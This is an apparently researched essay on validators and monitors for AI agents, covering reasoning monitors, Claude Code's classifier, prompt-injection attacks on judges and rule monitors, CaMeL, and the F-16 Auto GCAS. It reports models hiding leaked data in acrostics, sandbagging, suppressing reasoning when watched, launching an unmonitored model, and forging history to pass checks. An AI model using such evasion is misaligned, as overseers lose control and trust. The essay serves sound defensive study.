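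These results are good evidence that a monitor misses a lot when it sees only actions. But the suite includes many questions that a monitor could hardly answer from actions alone, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer, and few operators would write a rule about that. The scores therefore measure how much a monitor can find out about a model, which is a broader question than how many forbidden actions get through.

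The comparison between models is less clear. Astra scored lower than Sol with the reasoning-only monitor at most lengths of reasoning, and higher with the action-only monitor. Part of the higher action-only score is a real improvement, since Astra more often mentioned in its final answers the hint it had used, but part of it isn't. In one test, both models smuggled the same confidential sales figures out of a company, and according to OpenAI, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding them. It usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions.

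### When the planner has something to hide

Other tests in the system card give Astra a forbidden task and sometimes tell it to avoid detection. They show a different pattern:

| Instruction to Astra | Monitor that reads only reasoning | Monitor that reads the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted storage server | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| The same, with a notice that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
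| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose, without detection | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
| Write poor code on purpose, without detection | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

Nobody asked Astra to hide anything in the second test, but the notice alone led it to write much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. The monitor with the full record still caught them because the actions were so incriminating. A hard rule that limits which servers the planner may contact would work as well here, if every connection passes through the validator.

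Neither approach reliably detects deliberate failure, which researchers call sandbagging. A wrong answer is a permitted action, and it looks the same whether or not the model tried. A company can run the code and reject it if it fails, but that doesn't show whether the failure was intentional. The reasoning-only monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even when Sol was instructed to avoid detection. But this large advantage disappears with the next model, so it is hard to build a safeguard on it.

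The columns in the last two rows aren't directly comparable, because the reasoning-only monitor looked specifically for sandbagging, while the other monitor was the general first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system. Astra was also following instructions to misbehave, so the results measure what it can do. OpenAI reports that without such instructions, Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol.

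One result was reassuring for reasoning monitors. OpenAI asked both models to secretly solve hard maths problems while doing a programming task. It chose problems that Astra can't solve without writing out its reasoning. A monitor with the full record always detected the secret work. Harm that takes long deliberation may therefore show up in the reasoning, at least for now.

Actions alone can reveal a good deal, even without hard rules. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) tested language-model monitors that never see the agent's reasoning. The monitors rated 7,500 recorded runs of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five simulated settings, scoring each run from 1 to 10 for suspicion. In half of the runs, the agent had completed a secret harmful task, such as adding a hidden administrator account.

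Storf and colleagues scored the monitors' ratings only over the range where the false alarm rate stays below 20 percent. On this scale, a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. Their best simple monitors scored about 0.86, and further tuning mostly didn't help. A monitor tuned on runs from the same settings as the test scored 0.81, so unfamiliar data probably wasn't the main problem. These monitors read complete runs, whereas a validator has to decide before the run is complete. The test also left out the roughly 49 percent of assigned secret tasks that the agents failed to complete.

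### Reasoning that is missing, unreadable or untrue

Operators can't always get a planner's reasoning, and neither can specialist testers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra through the ordinary user interface, which provides summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

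The reasoning may also never be written as text. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language because the model uses a looped design, and that OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the extent of this. Even without looping, models need to write down less than they used to. The Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

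A checker that relies on reasoning needs a policy for proposals that arrive without it. If it blocks them all, it will stop a lot of harmless work whenever the provider's summaries fail to appear. If it lets them through, a planner can escape the check by writing no reasoning, as Astra sometimes did in the storage-server test.

Even when a checker receives the planner's reasoning, that reasoning may be untrue. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect dangerous actions, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In an older study of faithfulness, described in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that nudged them towards certain answers, and the models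 wrote plausible explanations that didn't match how they had reached their answers.

Newer models can also shape their reasoning on request. One set of tests has the model answer a question while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the change in architecture isn't responsible.

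Training can unintentionally make a planner's reasoning less useful to a checker. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained with a reward that differs from the stated task. Some learned to write reasoning that seemed to follow the task while their output exploited the reward, and others shortened their reasoning to a few uninformative phrases. The best monitoring score for any model and task was 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a coin toss. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one added only about 0.1 on average, because a stronger monitor can't recover information missing from the reasoning.

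Anwar and colleagues think that training can also repair some of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a deliberately flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. When the training also rewarded reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, the model learned to write genuine-looking solutions and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that helps predict the output reduced this behaviour. The result is encouraging for companies that train their own models, but an operator who rents a planner can't apply the method and would have to trust that the provider had.

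### A checker that the planner can persuade

Bad reasoning can make a checker less accurate than it would have been with no reasoning at all. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this on 800 recorded attempts at web tasks such as booking a hotel. Nine models use the screenshots, actions and agent's reasoning to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Another model rewrites the reasoning but leaves the screenshots and actions unchanged.

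In one case, the agent had to select 30 March as a check-in date but clicked on 31 March. In the rewritten reasoning, it claimed to have selected the 30th and received confirmation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked the original attempt as a failure but marked the version with rewritten reasoning as a success, although the click on the wrong date was still in the record.

Invented progress of this kind had the largest effect, raising the share of failures that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. A confident tone alone had a smaller effect, of 5 to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were harder to fool, but the manipulations that worked best on them still raised the share by 7 to 8 points. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from about 7.5 to 3 points for these two models, and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o.

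The judges were grading success, not safety, and the rewriting was deliberate, so the figures don't give the error rate of a safety checker in ordinary use. But they do show that judges sometimes accept a planner's account over the evidence in front of them. The same thing happened once in OpenAI's tests. Astra had instructions to start an unmonitored model, and it presented the change as a permitted, narrowly limited test alongside real work. A specialised monitor with the full record didn't rate the change suspicious enough to flag. A rule listing the approved servers for running models would have blocked it regardless of the explanation.

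A planner can still persuade a checker that doesn't read its reasoning. The monitors that Storf and colleagues tested had no access to reasoning, yet agents got past them by disclosing a suspicious action and describing it as harmless, or by giving a plausible technical excuse. A planner can put such excuses in its messages to the user or in code comments.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic accounted for this risk when it built a checker for Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent asked users to approve each command, and they accepted 93 percent of the requests. In auto mode, a language model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes everything else the agent wrote, including its descriptions of the calls, so that the agent can't talk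 the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

Harmless actions such as reading files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes through two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured these error rates:

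| Test set | Size | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks but causes more misses. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to real mistakes but also the least precise. It is based on 52 examples, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

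Anthropic also compared different inputs to the classifier, which is one of the few direct tests of whether a check before execution should read the agent's own text. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on the 52 real cases. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The comparison supports leaving the agent's text out, but not very strongly, because Anthropic gives no figures and added the messages and tool results together, so either could have caused the decline.

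With this design, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, though, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Reading the agent's reasoning wouldn't settle such a case, because only the user can give consent.

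Later improvements gave the classifier facts about the environment instead of the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's input now includes whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. On attacks written by Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after these and related changes. In a separate study, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands inserted into programming sessions, while paid testers who saw the same commands blocked 13.6 percent.

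An outside test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 253 actions in scenarios that differed in how much damage an action could do, among other things. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 percent of the acceptable ones. For the kinds of action that reach the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3 percent. The summary is a secondary source and the scenarios were built to be difficult, so these figures aren't estimates for everyday use. Still, the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent shows how much the same classifier's miss rate can depend on the choice of tasks.

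Some of Anthropic's rules come closer to hard limits. The classifier is supposed to never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. But a language model still has to recognise that a command would do this, so the rule has a miss rate too.

### Letting reasoning add blocks but never remove them

An operator who has access to the planner's reasoning can use it and still keep the validator's guarantee. One way is to have the validator apply its hard rules to the proposal first. If the proposal passes, a second checker reads the reasoning and may block the proposal, but it can't approve anything the rules forbid. This preserves the guarantee for a safety property, because blocking extra actions never creates a violation. If the reasoning is missing, false or persuasive, the operator loses the extra protection, but the hard rules still apply.

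Reading the planner's reasoning also leads to more false blocks. In OpenAI's tests, some innocent reasoning looked suspicious because Sol had considered a forbidden shortcut or tried one and undone it. Blocking on such evidence penalizes a planner for showing its reasoning, and if the blocks feed into training, the planner may learn to stop showing it. It may be better to send these cases to a person and block automatically only when a plan breaks a hard rule.

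Anthropic describes the two kinds of check as complementary. An action rule can stop a planner that conceals its reasons, and a checker that reads the reasoning can catch a planner whose actions look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring of the full record, including the reasoning, as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

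## Tests with hostile inputs

Error rates such as those for Claude Code's classifier describe how a checker performs on a particular set of cases, but an attacker can choose the cases. Suppose a judge misses 2 percent of emails that contain private data. An attacker with a copy of the judge can search for a wording it misses and send only that one, so the 2 percent average doesn't predict how often the attack will succeed.

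Many people may be able to choose an assistant's inputs. Dehghantanha lists outsiders who use it like anyone else, people who control a page or document it reads, suppliers of its software components, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service it relies on. Someone who controls a document may never use the assistant, so screening users won't stop them.

Clever wording can't defeat the payment cap, because the proof holds even for the worst stream of proposals. But a validator also depends on information that an attacker can try to falsify, such as the text a judge reads, the record of earlier events, and the category of each tool call.

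### How much an attacker can add to the risk

The certificate that Ray derives from past violations holds only if new violations resemble the old ones, and an attacker can make sure they don't. His Theorem 5 limits the damage from one kind of attack, in which the attacker changes the text that the judge reads, up to some maximum amount, while the proposed action stays the same. Let η be the most that such a change can add to the judge's miss rate at any threshold. If the operator calibrated the judge for a risk of δ over H steps, then under attack

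*risk ≤ δ + Hη.*

The chance that an episode contains a miss is at most δ, the risk the operator accepted, plus the most the attacker can add over all H steps. Calibration holds the average miss rate to δ/H per step, and the attacker adds at most η per step, so the total over H steps is at most δ + Hη.

With a target of 5 percent over 20 steps, an η of 0.01 raises the limit to 25 percent. An η of 0.05 raises it to 105 percent, which is too high to limit anything.

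An operator who knows η can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target of δ/H − η per step, which causes more false blocks. This works only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.0025 in the example. If η were 0.0015, the target would be 0.001, and the operator would need at least 999 past violations instead of 399 to avoid blocking everything. The operator also needs an upper bound on η, which testing attacks can't provide because a stronger attack may exist.

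Ray tried a single attack on 11 judges. He added the same short passage, fixed in advance, to the text of 35 violations from AgentDojo and counted how many each judge then rated below a risk of 0.5. These are six of the judges:

| Judge | Missed without the passage | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
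| Mistral Large 3 | 10 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 35 | 7 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 of 35 | 5 of 35 |

The miss rate rose by 0.20 to 0.60 for eight of the 11 judges. For the other three, including the last two in the table, the change could be due to chance. If η is near 0.20, the bound gives no protection over 20 steps.

The texts were the same bare instructions as in Ray's comparison of 23 judges, and he used one threshold throughout, so the test doesn't show how often a calibrated judge in a working assistant would fail. It also doesn't show that the Claude models resist such attacks in general, since an attacker could write a different passage for each judge.

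Adding a second judge may not help much. In a smaller test, Ray tried 12 passages against a pair of judges that blocks whenever either one flags a violation. For 41 percent of the 34 violations tested, a single passage was enough to get the violation past both judges. He had selected violations that a judge originally caught, so the figure doesn't apply to violations in general.

### Replaying recorded attacks

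A monitor that applies formal rules to tool calls does not read persuasive text. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well such a monitor detects attacks. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing temporal-logic monitor, without giving it access to the agents' reasoning. Most of the recordings came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo supplied 6,680 attacked runs and 123 ordinary ones by GPT-4o. STAC supplied 483 attacks, each of which leads to a harmful action through steps that look harmless.

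They wrote five general rules, each for one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. Every rule requires an earlier approval. The first is

*□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))*

where ∀a means "for every action a". At every step, the agent may take a destructive action only if an approval for it has already occurred.

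In STAC chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool that confirms the deletion, and deletes the record. The monitor ignores the first two calls and records the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. It raises no alarm because the approval came first. In chain 0, the monitor raises an alarm because it finds an export with no prior approval.

Every STAC chain is an attack, so the monitor should have flagged chain 395. It did not because it counted the agent's own call to a confirmation tool as an approval, and the rule does not require approval from a person. Most of the other missed chains end in an action outside the five types, such as a change to a spam filter.

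The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC chains and 70.1 percent of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded, but they also flagged 29.3 percent of the ordinary runs. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, about 41 of every 42 alarms would be false. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help people decide which runs to review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

These errors arise because the recordings lack the facts the rules depend on, not because of the monitoring software. Two other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so the first rule amounts to "never destroy anything", and a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, users and attackers both want to move money, and the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks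 and 79.2 percent of ordinary runs. The recordings also have no timestamps, which rules out testing a requirement such as "approved within the last 24 hours".

Approvals are missing largely because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start. In STAC, the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. Agents in τ-bench have to ask before they change anything, and 52.5 percent of its 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval at the right point. But τ-bench has no attacks, so a fair test of these rules would need to combine its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

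Kekatos and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs by 22 different models. Across the models, the same monitor with the same rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 percent of successful attacks and between 16.7 and 34.8 percent of ordinary runs. The monitor can be used with any planner, but its detection rate clearly depends on the planner.

The alarms often came early enough to matter:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | STAC chains |
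|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

A validator that checks calls before execution could still stop the attack in the second row. A system that only alerts a person needs more notice, but on AgentDojo even the early alarms had a median lead of one call. The replayed runs were recorded without a validator, so they can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block.

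### Errors in classifying tool calls

A rule about destructive actions works only if the monitor correctly identifies them. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so whenever an agent added someone to a Slack workspace or removed them, the monitor recorded an approval and stopped applying the rules for the rest of the run. The program also classified looking up past transactions as moving money.

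Correcting the first error alone raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. Correcting both errors raised detection across AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent. Kekatos and colleagues disclose that they made these corrections after the first results had exposed the errors, so the final figure doesn't come from a fully independent test.

Even the corrected program agreed with hand-made labels for only 47 of 54 tools. Under alternative classifications, 69.0 to 79.9 percent of successful AgentDojo attacks were flagged, as were 26.0 to 43.9 percent of ordinary runs. These averages understate the problem when an attacker is looking for gaps, because one misclassified tool can be exploited repeatedly. An operator can avoid the guesswork by categorizing each tool by hand, but then someone has to keep the list up to date.

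### A history that an attacker can forge

Provenance made the rules more precise. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The final call looks equally ordinary in both, but a rule that allows payments only to known payees can distinguish them:

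*□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))*

On GPT-4o's banking runs, replacing the general rule about money with this one cut the share of ordinary runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent. There were only 25 ordinary runs, but the new rule also removed 75 false alarms from a pool of 700 ordinary banking runs by many models. The share of successful attacks flagged fell too, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent on GPT-4o's runs. The new rule will also miss a request that Ana plants in an invoice if she is already a supplier.

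Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule. The monitor classified a payee as known based on how the earlier text looked, so a forged entry could pass for a real record. The forgery only had to get past the monitor, and one forged entry was enough for 94 percent of the 403 banking attacks that the rule had flagged to pass. The same method worked on 99 percent of the 203 attacks flagged by a similar rule about email recipients.

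They closed this gap by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. A payee now counts as known only if the account appears in the result of a lookup the agent actually made. A planted entry doesn't come from such a lookup, and none of the forged entries worked when they repeated the test. The new rule flagged exactly as many attacks and ordinary runs as the old one. It doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the service that answers the lookup or can forge the lookup itself.

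The two versions of the rule gave identical results on recordings without forged entries, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one of them was almost useless against this attack.

Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, but the recordings lack the information needed to check them. An operator's own validator could log that information as the assistant works.

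### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where values come from, but it starts by preventing untrusted text from shaping the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program containing the tool calls to make.
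2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, a second language model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies and allows or refuses the call.

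If the user asks the assistant to pay today's invoice, the program contains one payment. Text that Ana has hidden in the invoice can't add another, because the model that wrote the program never read the invoice. The hidden text can still change the account number that the second model extracts. To prevent that, the operator needs a policy, such as refusing to pay any account whose number comes only from an invoice. The text can also influence which branch the program takes if the plan treats overdue invoices differently from the rest.

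This protection doesn't depend on which language models fill the two roles, and it doesn't require access to their weights or reasoning. But as with multi-execution, the operator has to control what the planner reads, so they can't simply wrap CaMeL around a finished agent that reads its own email.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful, though estimates of how much differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output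 before seeing any of it. For CaMeL to work reasonably well, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". CaMeLoT adds a check before the run begins. It translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search every possible path for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it treats loops as if they could run any number of times. The check can establish that every path includes a call to close the ticket, but the ticket service may still fail during the run.

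### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for information on job applicants, had it summarised, and asked another agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent treated the entire message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

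Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with at least two agents in a hierarchy and one untrusted tool has the weakness in this example, provided the agents can pass on what their tools return.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their provenance records when they pass from one agent to another. To test the remedy, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup:

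| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents went through a message between agents. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

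A low attack rate in the first column can be poor evidence of safety. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these were the benchmark's own attacks, and that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's rate may be low partly because the model gets little done. It completed only 27.8 percent of the ordinary tasks.

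The design of multi-CaMeL also gives a reason to expect its zeros in the test. If the interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, however an attacker words it. But the experiments used no policies on data, so they don't test how well multi-CaMeL would protect the account number on Ana's invoice.

### Manipulated robot planners

A robot's operator can also leave the planner exposed to hostile inputs and check its plans, as RoboGuard does for robots controlled by language models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists RoboGuard among the checks that can substitute for physical trials. Like the payment cap, such a check doesn't need to detect the manipulation, but an attacker who can falsify the description of the robot's surroundings that the check relies on can make a dangerous plan look safe.

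Attacks on robots are harder to score than attacks on office software, because someone has to judge what the robot did, whereas a bank's records show whether money moved. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 automatic judges scored only 0.77 on a test of whether robots had completed handling tasks. The score is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If a judge of attacks were right 77 percent of the time on both, and 2 percent of attacks succeeded, it would count about 24 percent as successes, and almost all of those would be failed attacks. A simulator can read the robot's position directly, but it still needs a correct definition of success. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of failed runs involved a success condition that the instructions either left out or contradicted.

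## Records of validators in use, and incident reports

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, or from tests in which someone chose the tasks and attacks. Some validators have also worked for years on real machines, where emergencies are unplanned. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has on many of its F-16 fighters. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, flies it clear and hands control back to the pilot.

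The planner in this case is a person, but the system is still model-agnostic because it uses only the aircraft's motion and a map of the terrain. It makes the same decision whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

### How Auto GCAS decides

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, outlines the calculation that the aircraft's computers carry out during flight:

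1. They predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. It would roll to wings level, pull up at 5 g and climb.
2. They read the terrain heights around that path from a stored map and keep the highest point at each distance.
3. They compare the path with this terrain profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the aircraft would only just clear the ground, they start the recovery.

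As in Black-Box Simplex, the planner can do anything as long as the fallback still works. The check is cautious because it keeps only the highest terrain point at each distance, so it treats a valley beside a ridge as if it were as high as the ridge.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last of three priorities, although a validator that guaranteed collision avoidance would have to rank it first. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system must above all avoid doing harm, such as pushing the aircraft or the pilot beyond their limits. It must also not interfere with low flying and combat. Skoog adds that it may act only when it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. If an integrity check finds a fault in the data, the system should therefore leave the aircraft to the pilot, even if the aircraft then crashes. In Ray's terms, the designers gave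 up some soundness to get closer to transparency, which suits a planner who usually has a good reason for flying low.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late an Air Force collision avoidance system could wait before acting. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the engineers measured the result in time, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Height is a poor measure because a pilot 1,000 feet up has 20 seconds when descending at 50 feet per second, but less than two seconds in a steep dive. The engineers used the term "nuisance budget" for the interval between the moment a pilot would no longer find an automatic recovery annoying and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to start its recovery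 within that interval, despite any errors in its position, its map and its autopilot.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. False alarms affect safety as well as comfort, because pilots can switch off a validator that interferes too often. The interviews covered only test pilots, who knew the system much better than most pilots would.

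### Test recoveries and saves

By the autumn of 2010, the Air Force had tested the system on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and, Shapiro reports, no failures. The recoveries weren't a random sample of emergencies, because the test plan Skoog describes required engineers to simulate every run beforehand and crews to begin with at least four seconds to spare and never go below 1.5 seconds. A random sample of that size with no failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tests are strong evidence that the mechanism works in planned dives, but weaker evidence that it works in unplanned emergencies.

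The Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in 2014. Shapiro counts four saves by May 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved as of July 2020. Two undated pages give higher totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

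Counting an incident as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor saw the jet roll upright and climb, but couldn't tell whether the student had woken up or the system had taken over until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight. Lockheed Martin describes a student's recovery in which the pilot regained consciousness during the automatic manoeuvre and pulled harder, so both the system and the pilot contributed.

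The totals are also higher than the Air Force expected. Shapiro reports a forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, but by July 2020 AFRL credited it with 11. Perhaps the forecast was too low, the early years were unusual, or pilots took more risks. Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively. They were particularly concerned about two arrows on the pilot's display that come together as a recovery approaches. The arrows help pilots anticipate the system, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can go. If that happens, the count includes rescues from dives that pilots would not have attempted without the system.

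### The missing denominators

To calculate a success rate from a count of saves, an analyst would also need to know how many times aircraft with the system on hit the ground or came close to it. The number of flying hours and unnecessary recoveries would help too.

This problem had already affected the programme once. The system worked by the early 1990s, but Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study behind it had counted accidents without accounting for flying hours. He rechecked the accident reports and added the hours. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or couldn't react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. The Air Force then approved the system.

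Sources disagree about the share of aircraft losses caused by ground collisions. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses to pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, while AFRL attributes about half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. The two figures may cover different aircraft or different kinds of accident. Both organizations attribute 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

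AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these fatal accidents. Lyons and colleagues more cautiously describe a design target of up to 98 percent of historical incidents. The number is an estimate of how the system would have performed in accidents that happened without it. Ray's proof about unguarded logs shows that such an estimate can't account for how the planner changes once the validator is there, for example when a pilot relies on the arrows.

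A comparison with similar aircraft that lacked the system could provide better evidence. But the Air Force didn't assign the system at random, and newer aircraft may differ from older ones in their missions and pilots as well as their software.

### What F-16 accidents can establish

An accident report can reveal failures that a count of successful interventions leaves out, but it is evidence about the validator only once someone has established what the validator was doing at the time.

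In April 2018, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team crashed during practice. A U.S. Air Force investigation reconstructed the last seconds from flight data. After a pull of more than 8 g, the pilot stopped making deliberate control inputs about 3,500 feet above the ground, with the aircraft falling at 640 feet per second. At the dive angle it reached shortly afterwards, the aircraft could not recover safely from below 2,300 feet, so the pilot had at most about two seconds to start a recovery. The pilot began to pull back at roughly 400 feet, some five seconds after the inputs had stopped, and the aircraft hit the ground a second later.

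Two seconds is too short for anyone on the ground to notice the problem and radio a warning in time for the pilot to act. The range safety officer's call to recover came just as the aircraft hit the ground. This is a strong case for an automatic system, but the timing alone doesn't show whether one failed. If Auto GCAS was on and had good data, it missed a crash it should have prevented. If the aircraft lacked the system or the pilot had turned it off, the crash is an example of flying without a validator.

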